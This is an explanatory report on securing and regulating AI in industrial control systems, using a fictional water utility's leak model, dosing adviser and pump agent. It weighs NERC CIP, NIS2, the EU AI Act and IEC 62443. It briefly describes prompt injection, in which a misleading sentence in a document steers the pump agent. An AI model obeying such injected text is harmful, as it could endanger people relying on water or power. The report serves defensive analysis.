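# Security Hardening and Incident Reporting for AI in Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructure

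## Industrial control systems and the AI now used in them

Industrial control systems (ICS) are the computers, controllers and instruments that run physical processes. They keep the voltage on a power line steady, open and close pipeline valves, and dose chlorine into drinking water. They are part of operational technology (OT), the general term for computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT).

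Operators of this infrastructure are now adding AI to it. Power grid operators have routinely used statistical forecasts for decades. Machine-learning models that predict equipment failures are newer, chatbots that help interpret alarms are newer still, and in a few places AI software has started to change settings by itself. Most of the rules for securing control systems and reporting incidents in them still assume equipment that changes rarely, behaves predictably and comes from known suppliers.

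### How a control system works

A fictional water utility supplies a town of 80,000 people from one treatment works, several pumping stations and a handful of storage tanks. Sensors measure pressure, flow, tank levels and chlorine, while actuators (motors, valves and dosing pumps) do the physical work. A programmable logic controller (PLC) connects the two. Many times a second, this small, rugged computer reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the actuators. A typical instruction starts a pump when the water level in a tank falls below two metres and stops it at four. Engineers often write these programs in ladder logic, a notation that imitates the wiring diagrams of old electrical relays. The same inputs always produce the same outputs, and an engineer can trace by hand why a pump started.

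SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software sits above the controllers. It gathers readings from all the sites, displays them, raises alarms and passes commands back down. A database called the historian stores old readings. The plant staff who work at the screens are often called operators, but in this report "operator" always means the organisation that owns or runs the infrastructure.

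A dangerous process usually also has a safety instrumented system. This has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only job is to shut the process down when a reading crosses a hard limit. If chlorine gas leaks in the store room at the works, the safety system closes the cylinder valve, whatever the PLC is doing. Engineers keep it separate from the ordinary controls so that a single fault or intruder can't disable both.

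Security specialists try to protect three properties of a system: confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (nobody tampers with it) and availability (it works when people need it). Offices often worry most about confidentiality, while industrial plants usually reverse the order and put availability first. An outsider who sees the level of one tank learns almost nothing, but if the controllers freeze for an hour at peak demand, homes lose water, and if a dosing pump sticks open, people may get hurt. Protecting people, property and the environment from equipment failures like the stuck pump is called functional safety. These priorities explain habits that look careless to an IT department. A utility may put off a software patch for months because installing it means a restart, and a control-room screen may stay logged in all night because locking operators out in an emergency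 is worse than letting a colleague see the screen without permission.

Some plant data does need to be kept secret. The main official guidance on AI in plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries. They single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documentation, which stay useful to an attacker for years. They also warn that AI models may retain patterns from their training data. A pressure reading is normally stale within minutes, but a model trained on years of readings may hold patterns from them for much longer.

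### Four techniques under one name

The agencies define AI broadly enough to include ladder logic, but they focus on machine learning, language models and AI agents because these raise the harder safety and security problems. The differences are easiest to see on a single task, such as predicting tomorrow's water demand.

A traditional statistical model might be one line long:

demand = a + b × temperature + c × weekend

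Here "weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 otherwise, and the software fits the numbers a, b and c to past records. An engineer can see that each extra degree adds b to the demand, and can question whether that is right.

A machine-learning model learns the relationship from data instead of having its form specified in advance, so it can detect combinations that the formula misses, such as a hot Saturday after a dry fortnight. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that such models now often beat the classical ones at forecasting on the power grid. However, a neural network may contain thousands or millions of fitted numbers, hardly any of which means anything by itself. It is also subject to drift, losing accuracy as the plant or its surroundings move away from the training data. For example,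 a new housing estate can make last year's demand model wrong even though nothing has broken.

Large language models are machine-learning models that take in text and produce text. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The models sometimes fabricate facts, and they are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in the input makes the model follow an outsider's instructions.

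An AI agent is software that uses a model of any type to choose and carry out actions. Permission to act distinguishes an agent from an adviser, so a language model that displays advice on a screen becomes an agent if its output goes to a controller instead.

It helps to classify AI in a plant by what it can change as well as by how it produces its output. Some modern PLCs, for example, run small pre-trained models that help hold equipment in a known safe state. Few people would call these models agents, yet they affect the physical process more directly than most chatbots do.

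### Where AI sits in the plant

Engineers describe the layout of an industrial network with the Purdue model, developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s. It arranges devices in levels, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the business offices at the top. Traffic should pass only between neighbouring levels, and the boundary between the plant (levels 0 to 3) and the office (levels 4 and 5) is the best guarded. CISA and its co-authors list AI uses for each level.

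| Level | What sits there | At the water utility | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Pressure gauges, pumps, valves | Mostly a source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The controller in each pumping station | Small predictive models for anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a safe state |
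| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operating screens | The screens for the treatment process | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert plant staff |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management | The historian and its server | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to plant staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary IT | Billing, planning, email | Language models and agents for office workflows; threat detection across plant and office data |

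Predictive models thus belong mainly to levels 0 to 3. The agencies put language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the operator has exported from the plant. The list includes both "established and potential" uses, so it can't be used to count what operators have installed.

The division is already less clear-cut than in the table. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, is piloting an assistant named Genie. Stewart and colleagues describe Genie as a combination of generative AI, machine learning and fixed rules that reads free-text outage reports and matches them against SCADA and weather data. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, offers a tool that answers plain-English questions about alarms and the state of the network, with summaries laid out for control-room use. Both tools only advise, but unlike AI that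 drafts memos at level 4, they inform decisions about a live grid.

Vendors are also building AI into the devices themselves. The meter company Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid, so that models can run in the meter. According to CISA, some devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work. A device that connects directly to its manufacturer bypasses the several boundaries that the Purdue model puts between a sensor and the internet.

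### How much AI operators actually use

In November 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, concluded in a white paper on real-time operations that arguing over whether AI should enter control rooms was pointless because this was "already happening". The paper drew on a survey and interviews with people across the industry. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, a trade body, companies ranged from actively avoiding the technology to embracing it. NERC worried most about how staff and AI would work together, arguing that new control-room technology had often failed at first because designers paid too little attention to how people would work with it.

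Ten months later, Stewart and colleagues reviewed AI use at electric utilities and found that it arrives by three routes. Large utilities build or test their own tools, small ones mostly buy products that already include AI, and some AI comes embedded in devices such as smart meters. The uses they list are mostly detection and prediction, such as finding faults, forecasting load and predicting which transformer will fail next. Operators are still cautious about fully autonomous control.

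The best example cited of AI that closes the loop is Entergy Louisiana's system, which analyses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided over 48,000 outage minutes. That is impressive if true, but nobody can directly observe a prevented outage. Part of the benefit comes from sending crews to replace transformers early, which is maintenance planning and has little to do with automatic control.

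The Idaho team also rated how severe the consequences could be if the AI in each use failed or was attacked. Predictive maintenance rated lowest, fault location moderate to high, and autonomous grid control highest. Unusually, the team then rated the risk of not using AI, because slow manual work has dangers too. That risk was "high" for fault detection but only "moderate" for autonomous control. By these ratings, the case for AI is weakest where it controls the grid autonomously. The ratings are expert judgements, not incident statistics, and the team warns that they could change depending on how a utility sets up the system.

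Estimates of AI adoption in 2026 vary widely. In April, Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities. All of them were piloting or deploying "traditional" AI, 68% generative AI and 38% AI agents, according to the trade magazine T&D World. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) reports that 62% of utility firms are deploying industrial AI at scale. S&P Global found that 27% of energy and utility companies call AI agents "fully integrated" across the organisation. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) covers a July survey about AI for OT cybersecurity, in which only 5.0% of respondents had an agent in production and another 16.2% were running a pilot.

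Much of the gap comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Deloitte counted pilots together with real deployments. S&P Global asked about whole companies, so an agent that sorts invoices counts the same as one that switches a feeder. Cisco and Nozomi Networks both sell to this market, which is a reason to treat their headline findings with care. None of these figures measures the share of plants in which AI can change a physical setting. Verdantix's *Market Insight* comes closest, with a qualitative assessment that adoption is speeding up in forecasting, asset work and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control.

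Water utilities are further behind. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023), the oldest of the studies cited here but the one with the soundest sample, examined 49 large US utilities chosen at random. It found that 12 of them (24%) had used AI in some form, always in experimental, manual or partial versions. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (August 2026), based on 100 professionals, still described AI adoption in asset management as "almost nonexistent". The engineering firm Black & Veatch asked more than 600 people in the US water industry to rate expertise in data science and AI from 0 to 5, and the result was 1.78. Only 19% said they made effective use of the data they already collect. Smart Cities Dive, citing another industry survey, reported that nearly half of water utilities have no established priorities for governing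 AI.

Only 11.9% of respondents to Nozomi Networks' survey had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of service. This figure matters more here than the adoption rates because an operator that hasn't done this mapping can't say which of its AI tools need protecting as control equipment.

Surveys and conferences on "AI in OT" also tend to mix attackers' use of AI with industrial organisations' own use of it. An October webcast, SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), covered both malware that adapts to evade defences and the AI that industrial organisations adopt. Such malware can hit a plant that contains no AI, and a plant's own AI can fail without an attack. The subject here is AI as part of the plant, and attackers are relevant only where they target that AI or work through it.

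### Three AI components at one water utility

An AI component is a machine-learning model, language-model tool or AI agent that is part of an OT system or feeds decisions into one. The fictional water utility has three, which would put it well ahead of most real utilities in adopting AI, given the figures above.

| | Pressure model | Dosing adviser | Pump agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Machine learning | Language model | AI agent built on a language model |
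| What it reads | Pressure and flow readings from the historian | Water-quality readings, lab results, manuals, shift notes | Tank levels, demand forecasts, electricity prices, maintenance orders |
| What it can change | Nothing; it flags probable leaks | Nothing directly; it recommends chemical doses to plant staff | Pump speeds and start times |
| Where it runs | A server at the works | A cloud company's computers | A server at the works, with remote access for the vendor |
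| Who supplies it | The SCADA vendor, which also trained the model | A software vendor, using another company's model | The pump vendor, using another company's model |

In this table, a vendor is a company that sells or maintains control equipment or software, and the model developer is the company that trained the model. The pressure model's vendor is also its developer, but the other two models have separate vendors and developers, and the utility may never have spoken to the developer. The dosing adviser is also a hosted model, which means it runs on somebody else's computers and the utility reaches it over a network.

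The pressure model is mostly harmless because it can't write to anything. If it misses a burst main, the plant staff still have their ordinary alarms, as long as they keep watching them. The dosing adviser is harder to classify. Stewart and colleagues match a model's location to the stakes. They reserve the public cloud for low-consequence uses, assign cloud models working on locally held data to "moderate" uses, and keep high-consequence uses on site or in the field device. Whether a chlorine dose counts as moderate depends on how carefully someone checks the advice before entering it. The pump agent acts without anyone entering its decisions, so a bad one can empty a tank or send a pressure surge through old pipes before an operator notices.

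### Hardening, incident reporting and three difficulties

Hardening means reducing the ways people can attack or misuse a system. In a plant, this involves separating networks, limiting access, and controlling changes to equipment and software.

Incident reporting means notifying a regulator or another authority when something goes wrong with a system. Each set of rules specifies what counts as an incident, who must report it and how quickly.

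Security hardening and incident reporting are well established for conventional control equipment. It is unclear whether they can also cover AI components and, where they fall short, how to divide the extra duties between the operator and the vendor or model developer. Three features of AI make this hard.

AI components change on a different schedule from the rest of the plant. The PLC program in a pumping station may run unchanged for ten years, while the company that supplies the dosing adviser's model may replace it several times in one year. The utility may not notice a replacement until the advice looks different. Freezing the software also causes problems, because the pressure model will become less accurate if nobody retrains it.

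They are also opaque. When a PLC opens the wrong valve, an engineer can trace the fault to a particular piece of logic, but when the pump agent stops a pump, the log may contain an exact record of what it did and no reliable explanation of why. This makes it difficult to approve the agent beforehand, and to determine afterwards whether the cause was an attack, a malfunction or a sensible response to unusual conditions.

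The supply chain behind the dosing adviser includes a vendor, a model developer and a cloud company, but the utility may have a contract with only the vendor. A large operator might push for notice of model changes or for access to records after a failure. Stewart and colleagues observe that small utilities often lack the bargaining power to get a supplier to adjust a product at all. These utilities also tend to buy their AI ready-made.

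## Which AI components the rules cover

Rule-makers decide which AI components to cover mainly by device, organisation or function. North America's grid standards cover devices whose failure would disturb the grid within minutes. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers all the computer systems that a listed company or public body uses. The EU's AI Act looks at the AI's function and reserves its heavier duties for AI with a role in safety. The same component can therefore fall under one of these rules but not another.

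### By device: the 15-minute test

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the mandatory security rules for the bulk electric system (BES), meaning high-voltage lines, larger power stations and the control centres that run them. About 1,673 US organisations must comply, according to the Federal Register (2026) order approving the latest revisions.

NERC's glossary has long defined a cyber asset as a programmable electronic device, including its hardware, software and data. It counts as a BES Cyber Asset, the kind of asset the rules protect, if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm equipment that the grid's reliable operation depends on within 15 minutes of the moment the asset was needed or went wrong. The definition disregards redundancy in the affected equipment, such as a spare line or transformer. The operator then sorts its systems into high, medium and low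 impact, and the low tier carries much lighter duties.

The test works well for conventional equipment. A controller that opens a circuit breaker meets it within a fraction of a second, while a billing server could be down for a week without affecting the power supply. Some AI is just as easy to classify. The rules cover an agent that can switch a line, but not a model that predicts next month's transformer failures.

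It is harder to say whether the rules cover AI that only gives advice. Tom Alrich, a long-time blogger on the grid standards, addressed this in *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, a February 2026 post on Energy Central. He thinks an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid, but he sees no CIP problem with a language model that advises authorised staff. He reasons that none of the requirements apply because the model itself has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes.

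That is one commentator's reading, not a ruling by NERC, and it seems weak when staff must decide quickly. Alrich himself describes CIP as covering systems that monitor the grid as well as systems that control it, and a monitoring screen also affects the grid only when someone acts on it. If plant staff have ten minutes to relieve an overloaded line and follow a language model's advice to switch the wrong one, the mistake affects the grid well within the limit. Much depends on how long staff have to check the advice and what else they can check it against.

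With a hosted model, there may not even be an asset to test, because the definition describes a device. The devices that run the model belong to a cloud company, which may spread the work over many machines and move it between data centres. The operator can't lock the rooms that hold those machines or vet everyone with access to them, and CIP calls for both for its better-protected systems. The operator could list its own end of the connection as the asset, but that would secure the connection and leave the model outside the rules.

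The March 2026 revisions don't resolve this. GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to explicitly address cloud deployment. FERC replied in a footnote to the order in the Federal Register that the issue was outside the scope of the proceeding.

The 11 revised standards that FERC approved should help with AI on the operator's own machines. They accommodate virtualisation, which means running several software-defined computers on one physical machine. NERC added four terms, among them "Virtual Cyber Asset" and "Shared Cyber Infrastructure", and rewrote 18 others, including "BES Cyber Asset". An operator that runs a model in a virtual machine on its own server should now find it easier to say what the asset is. The new standards become mandatory in July 2028, but operators could adopt them early from late November 2026.

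The same order changes what happens when a covered system can't meet a requirement. Operators used to apply for permission to deviate, but under the new wording they can invoke an exception themselves. NERC's example was a "black box" device with few settings. FERC worried that nobody would know how often operators used the exception, so it ordered NERC to write clear criteria, collect reports from operators that use it, and submit yearly figures. A sealed AI product may well fit the black-box description, so some AI components could come under CIP and still be exempt from individual requirements, as long as the operator reduces the risk in some other way.

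The impact tiers also limit what the standards cover. NERC reviewed the whole set of standards in a roadmap it released in January 2026. Soo Jin Kim, NERC's vice president of engineering and standards, said the review found that a growing share of operational technology plays a critical role in running the grid but falls outside the medium- and high-impact requirements, the American Public Power Association reports. She named low-impact systems, third-party operators and a newly registered class of "inverter-based resources", which are mostly smaller solar, wind and battery sites. Such sites often run unstaffed and under remote control, so they are natural places to try out autonomous AI. The remedies the association reports are general, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication and better protection for traffic over public networks.

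### By organisation: NIS2

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 avoids most of these puzzles. It covers listed sectors, including energy, drinking water, waste water, transport and parts of manufacturing. Within them, it applies to most organisations with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both turnover and assets, and to some smaller ones. These organisations must manage the security risks to the network and information systems they use for their operations or services. Such systems include networks, any device that processes data automatically under a program, and the data itself, so the rules cover both ladder logic and language models.

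The word "uses" matters most for hosted models. The water utility doesn't own the computers that run its dosing adviser, but it uses them to provide its service, so it has to manage the risk. NIS2 also requires every covered organisation to address supply-chain security.

But such a broad rule gives little guidance on any particular component. NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and a utility could plausibly satisfy an inspector with good access control and separated networks without ever testing whether its pressure model still finds leaks. The duties also fall on the utility. Cloud companies have NIS2 duties of their own because cloud computing is a listed sector, but training AI models is not a listed sector.

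### By function: the "safety component"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to risk. "High-risk" AI is legal but needs risk management, documentation, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and security. Most of this work falls on the "provider", the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. At the water utility, the provider is normally the vendor.

The Act lists AI as high-risk if its intended use is as a safety component in critical infrastructure. How far that reaches depends on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out on 19 May. The draft announces two conditions and then adds another, so the law firm behind McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) counts three, all of which must hold:

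1. The AI is a safety component.
2. Its intended use is in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
3. The organisation using it is a "critical entity", meaning that a member state has designated it under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

Because of the condition about critical entities, two towns could buy identical software and only one of them would have a high-risk system. The vendor may not know which, since a critical entity doesn't have to tell suppliers its status. The European Commission suggests that such an operator can demand high-risk compliance in its contract without explaining why.

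The list of sectors also has gaps. The draft leaves out oil, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations. Factories aren't on the list either. AI in a factory machine can still count as high-risk under the Act's rules for regulated products, but a 2026 amendment moves most of the regulation of this AI to the EU's machinery law. Equivalent AI requirements should apply under that law by 2 August 2028.

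For infrastructure, the draft recognises a safety component only where the AI directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It must do at least one of six jobs:

- detect situations that may directly lead to physical harm or damage, such as abnormal behaviour in the plant;
- detect the need for maintenance or inspection, where skipping it could directly put the infrastructure and people at risk;
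- prevent harm, for instance by blocking a start-up when something looks wrong;
- control or limit harm by adjusting how the infrastructure runs;
- soften the consequences, for instance by triggering a safe stop;
- control or supervise another system that does a safety job.

Two qualifications narrow this further. First, whoever classifies the AI should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This is looser than NERC's approach, which ignores spare grid equipment. Second, AI that serves only cybersecurity is excluded, such as a decoy system that lures attackers or a monitor that watches grid networks for intruders. CIP instead has a defined category for systems that control or monitor electronic access. The exclusion is awkward for AI that can respond to a suspected attack by itself, because after a false alarm it can cut off a working controller and stop a pump, just as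 an attacker can.

The European Commission illustrates the boundary with examples, most of which pair up across it.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grid monitoring | Spotting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Warning the control centre of a likely outage, as one precaution among several |
| Grid protection | Cameras, radar and drone control that guard the perimeter | Watching the grid's networks for cyberattacks |
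| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Physical structures | Recognising heavy objects on weak bridges | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems |
| Data centres | Controlling fire alarms | Predicting network load |

Most of these examples are sensible, but the two on grid monitoring are poorly distinguished, because a real product could easily match both descriptions. In one, anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability is high-risk. In the other, anomaly detection that plant staff check is not high-risk, because it merely enriches their decision-making.

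The reasoning about missed warnings is inconsistent too. The draft treats the outage-warning system as not high-risk, partly because a false alarm wouldn't cause an outage. It doesn't address what happens if the system fails to warn staff who have come to rely on it. Yet for the weak bridge, a missed detection is the danger that makes the AI high-risk. The draft even classes a real-time translation tool for transport staff as high-risk, although the tool only helps people understand each other.

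### The amended definition and the dates

In July 2026, after the draft came out, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it fulfils a safety function (its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property), or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The part about failure was already in the Act. The legislators added the clarification of "safety function" because they feared that the old wording made too much AI high-risk.

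Under another rule they added, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used only for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component. The paragraph after that rule makes an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, which does count as a safety component.

AI can be a safety component even when its intended purpose isn't safety. In the draft's chapter on regulated products, the European Commission describes AI that optimises combustion in a gas appliance, such as a household boiler, to save energy. If the design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire, the AI is a safety component. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill. DLA Piper's *Digital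 Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the same distinction in industry, between AI whose failure only wastes energy and AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown.

This matters because the vendor decides what a product is for. A vendor can describe almost any control software as an efficiency tool in its manuals and sales material, but that description doesn't change what happens when the software fails.

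The draft's infrastructure chapter makes little use of the failure test. It accepts AI as a safety component "only if" the AI does one of the six jobs, and it excludes systems that merely inform or optimise. A recital in the original Act offers some support for this, describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, and that the infrastructure can function without. But recitals only help to interpret a law's articles, and the new rule on optimisers applies to the entire Act, so the wider reading seems stronger, at least for AI that controls equipment.

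It is not yet certain which components the rules cover. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, it had apparently not published one. National authorities will probably start from the final text, so it matters whether the Commission aligns the infrastructure chapter with the amended Act.

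Operators and vendors have until 2 December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties for infrastructure, sixteen months later than first planned, and until 2 August 2028 to meet those for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use are exempt until their design changes significantly. The duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. Most still aren't. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

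### The three components under each approach

CIP doesn't cover water, so the device column below shows how it would apply if each component did a similar job in a grid control centre whose systems rate as medium or high impact. The organisation column applies if the utility is big enough for NIS2, which is likely for a town of 80,000. The function column applies if a member state has designated the utility as a critical entity. Without that designation, none of the three components is high-risk as critical infrastructure.

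| | By device (CIP) | By organisation (NIS2) | By function (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure model | Probably out | In | Probably in, unless the ordinary alarms count as a sufficient backup |
| Dosing adviser | Unclear: it only advises, and it may not be an asset | In | Out under the draft; arguable under the amended definition |
| Pump agent | In | In | Out under the draft if it only optimises; probably in under the amended definition |

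The pressure model may count as high-risk even though it is read-only. The European Commission's high-risk examples include AI used as a pressure sensor in water monitoring, and a model that flags leaks from pressure readings comes close to that. The vendor could argue that the plant's ordinary alarms are a backup, or that the model is meant to save water rather than protect people. Under CIP, a similar model would not meet the 15-minute test, but it might still need protection because the standards also cover other devices inside the same protected network.

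The dosing adviser's classification depends on how the vendor describes it and how the staff use it. It looks like the informational AI that the draft excludes if the manual says it saves chemicals, but if the manual says it keeps the water safe to drink, the vendor has come close to declaring a safety function. Under the failure test, the adviser is probably high-risk either way, because a wrong chlorine dose can make people ill, unless there is a reliable check between the advice and the dosing pump.

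The pump agent is the clearest case under CIP because its decisions reach the pumps immediately. Under the AI Act, its case resembles the boiler's. Its purpose is to move water cheaply, but it could cause a pressure surge that bursts a pipe, which is at least property damage. The vendor can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the product into harmless forecasting and scheduling modules, because the European Commission treats linked parts that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system and specifically mentions AI agents.

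Under the draft's reading, the component that can only monitor may be high-risk while the one that runs the pumps is not, which is hard to defend as a ranking of danger.

### When errors reach the process through plant staff

One objection to a functional test is that an AI component can cause physical harm without directly controlling any equipment. Suppose the dosing adviser recommends half the right amount of chlorine. A tired member of staff enters the figure and the PLC carries it out, with every conventional part of the system working as designed.

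One example in the European Commission's draft is hard to reconcile with the draft's general principle that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is high-risk. The example is a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance at 15-minute intervals, under human supervision. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead people inside and outside the company, affect grid stability and disrupt supply. It still classifies the system as not high-risk because it sees no direct link between the AI and the harm.

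There is a serious case, though, for leaving out most advisory AI. Nearly everything in a control room influences somebody's decision. If that were enough to bring a tool under the rules, a demand forecast and a tool for searching manuals would need the full high-risk paperwork, and vendors would pass the cost on to utilities that often have little AI expertise and tight budgets. Some utilities would then go without useful tools, and that is also dangerous, since Stewart and colleagues rated the risk of not using AI as high for fault detection on the grid.

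Exclusion is also reasonable where independent protection exists. If a separate chlorine analyser stops the dosing pump at a hard limit, bad advice within that limit is mostly a nuisance. But the vendor has to classify its product before selling it, and some customers may lack such an analyser. The vendor of a hosted adviser with hundreds of customers can't easily tell which ones do.

NIS2 still applies to whatever the AI Act leaves out, which is a point in favor of the narrow test. It requires protection against system failures and human error as well as attacks, but its duties are different and fall on the utility rather than the vendor. If the dosing adviser is high-risk under the AI Act, the vendor must test its accuracy, document its limits and design it so that staff can oversee it. Otherwise, the utility has to work all of this out for itself or negotiate for it in a contract, and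 small utilities have little bargaining power. CIP, by contrast, imposes no duties for a component that fails the 15-minute test and sits outside the protected network.

The objection is therefore strongest for advice about physical settings that staff have little time or means to check, and fairly weak for the rest. The amended definition could already cover such advice without any new law. Vendors would then have to consider what happens if staff follow wrong advice, and which protections would still work. If the final guidelines applied the failure test to infrastructure, they would cover the dosing adviser at plants with no independent check on the dose, but not the manual-search tool. Whether some uses also need outright limits is a separate question.

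## Which hardening controls work for AI components

Most security measures in a plant restrict who can reach a device and what they can change on it. They protect an AI component as well as they do a controller, because a firewall blocks a forbidden connection whatever software tries to open it. But an AI component can also make errors because of false readings or misleading text that arrives through channels the operator has deliberately left open. Access restrictions do little to prevent that, so an operator has to adapt some of them and add a few new measures.

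### How industrial hardening works

The main international standard is IEC 62443, a series developed by the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under this standard, the operator first divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment that need the same protection. The operator then decides what may pass through the connections between zones, called conduits. At the water utility, each pumping station could be a zone. The safety system in the chlorine store could be another, with a conduit that lets readings out and nothing in. An intruder who takes over the historian would still have to get through a conduit to reach a pump.

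The operator gives each zone a target security level, based on the attacker it should withstand:

1. Casual or accidental misuse, such as an employee plugging in the wrong laptop.
2. A deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills.
3. A sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems.
4. A sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation, such as a state might mount.

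The standard distinguishes this target from the level a product is capable of and the level the installed system achieves. A controller capable of level 3 achieves a much lower level if the installer leaves the default password in place. The technical requirements for each level fall into seven families: identifying users, limiting what they can do, protecting integrity, protecting confidentiality, restricting data flows, responding to events and keeping the system available.

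IEC 62443 also splits the duties. The operator, which the standard calls the "asset owner", assesses the risks, sets the targets and runs the security programme. The integrator must design and install a system that meets those targets. The manufacturer must develop its products securely and include the necessary security functions. This is sensible because only the operator knows how the loss of a particular pump would affect the town, but it depends on the manufacturer to fix flaws in a controller's code.

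AI fits this scheme awkwardly in two places. The split has no separate role for the model developer, which may have trained the model without knowing that it would be used in a waterworks. The security levels also rank attackers partly by their knowledge of control systems, but an attacker needs no such knowledge to insert a misleading sentence into a document that the pump agent reads. A zone built for level 3 could therefore fail against an attacker the standard would place at level 2.

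American operators also rely on the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide explains how to adapt the federal government's general catalogue of security controls to equipment that has to keep running. For example, a control room that can't risk locking staff out in an emergency may need a protection other than blocking an account after several wrong passwords.

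The current edition of NIST's guide to operational technology (OT) security, Revision 3, came out in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT. When NIST began work on the next edition in January 2026, its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) listed AI and machine learning among the technologies that might receive new or expanded guidance. NIST released the draft on 21 September and took comments until 30 November. The announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), highlights zero trust, asset management, network monitoring and extra sectors such as water, but does not list AI among the changes. For now, operators must look elsewhere for detailed advice on AI.

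### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most specific advice comes from CISA and its eight co-authors, who organise their guidance on AI in plants around four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Learn the risks it brings to a plant, find out how the system was developed, and train staff to check its output and to work without it.
2. **Consider whether to use it.** Compare it with simpler technology, then deal with data security, vendors and integration.
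3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Assign responsibilities, test the system, and bring it under the security processes the operator already has.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Monitor the system, keep people involved in critical decisions, and plan for its failure.

Under the second principle, the agencies want an operator to ask whether an established technology would do the job before it buys anything. They illustrate this with a fictional model that should warn of generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator writes down its targets in advance: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. It also requires that data collection not push network use above 80% of bandwidth, and that false alarms be rare enough that staff don't tire of them. The US National Security Agency, one of the co-authors, recommends in its own summary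 integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

The agencies' strongest statement about language models, made in a table of risks, is that these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can fabricate plausible but false information. The agencies use "safety" to mean only functional safety. Their examples of systems that can hurt people include those that deliver chemicals, so setting a chlorine dose is a safety decision by their definition.

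Whether the dosing adviser makes that decision depends on how carefully plant staff check its advice. The pump agent is a harder case because it has no separate mode for safety decisions. Most of its choices are about electricity costs, but one that sends a pressure surge through old pipes is a safety decision.

CISA and its co-authors also advise operators to limit AI's active control of a plant unless a person is in the loop, since problems can escalate before plant staff notice them. They do not rule out autonomous control, however. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene.

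All of this is voluntary. Under its closing disclaimer, the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law, so no regulator can fine a utility just for ignoring it. The agencies also admit that international AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that plants require.

### Three groups of controls

The main controls can be sorted by how well they suit AI components.

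| Group | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over unchanged | Separated networks | A firewall or one-way link blocks traffic whatever kind of software sends it |
| | Access control | An AI component needs an account with limited permissions, like any other program |
| | Logging | A log can record what a model did as easily as what a person did |
| Needs adapting | Asset inventory | One server may hold several models, and a hosted model runs on no machine the operator owns |
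| | Known good state | A model's files can be intact while its accuracy has dropped |
| | Intrusion detection | Harmful input can arrive over a permitted connection in a normal format |
| | Testing | Nobody can try every input, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time |
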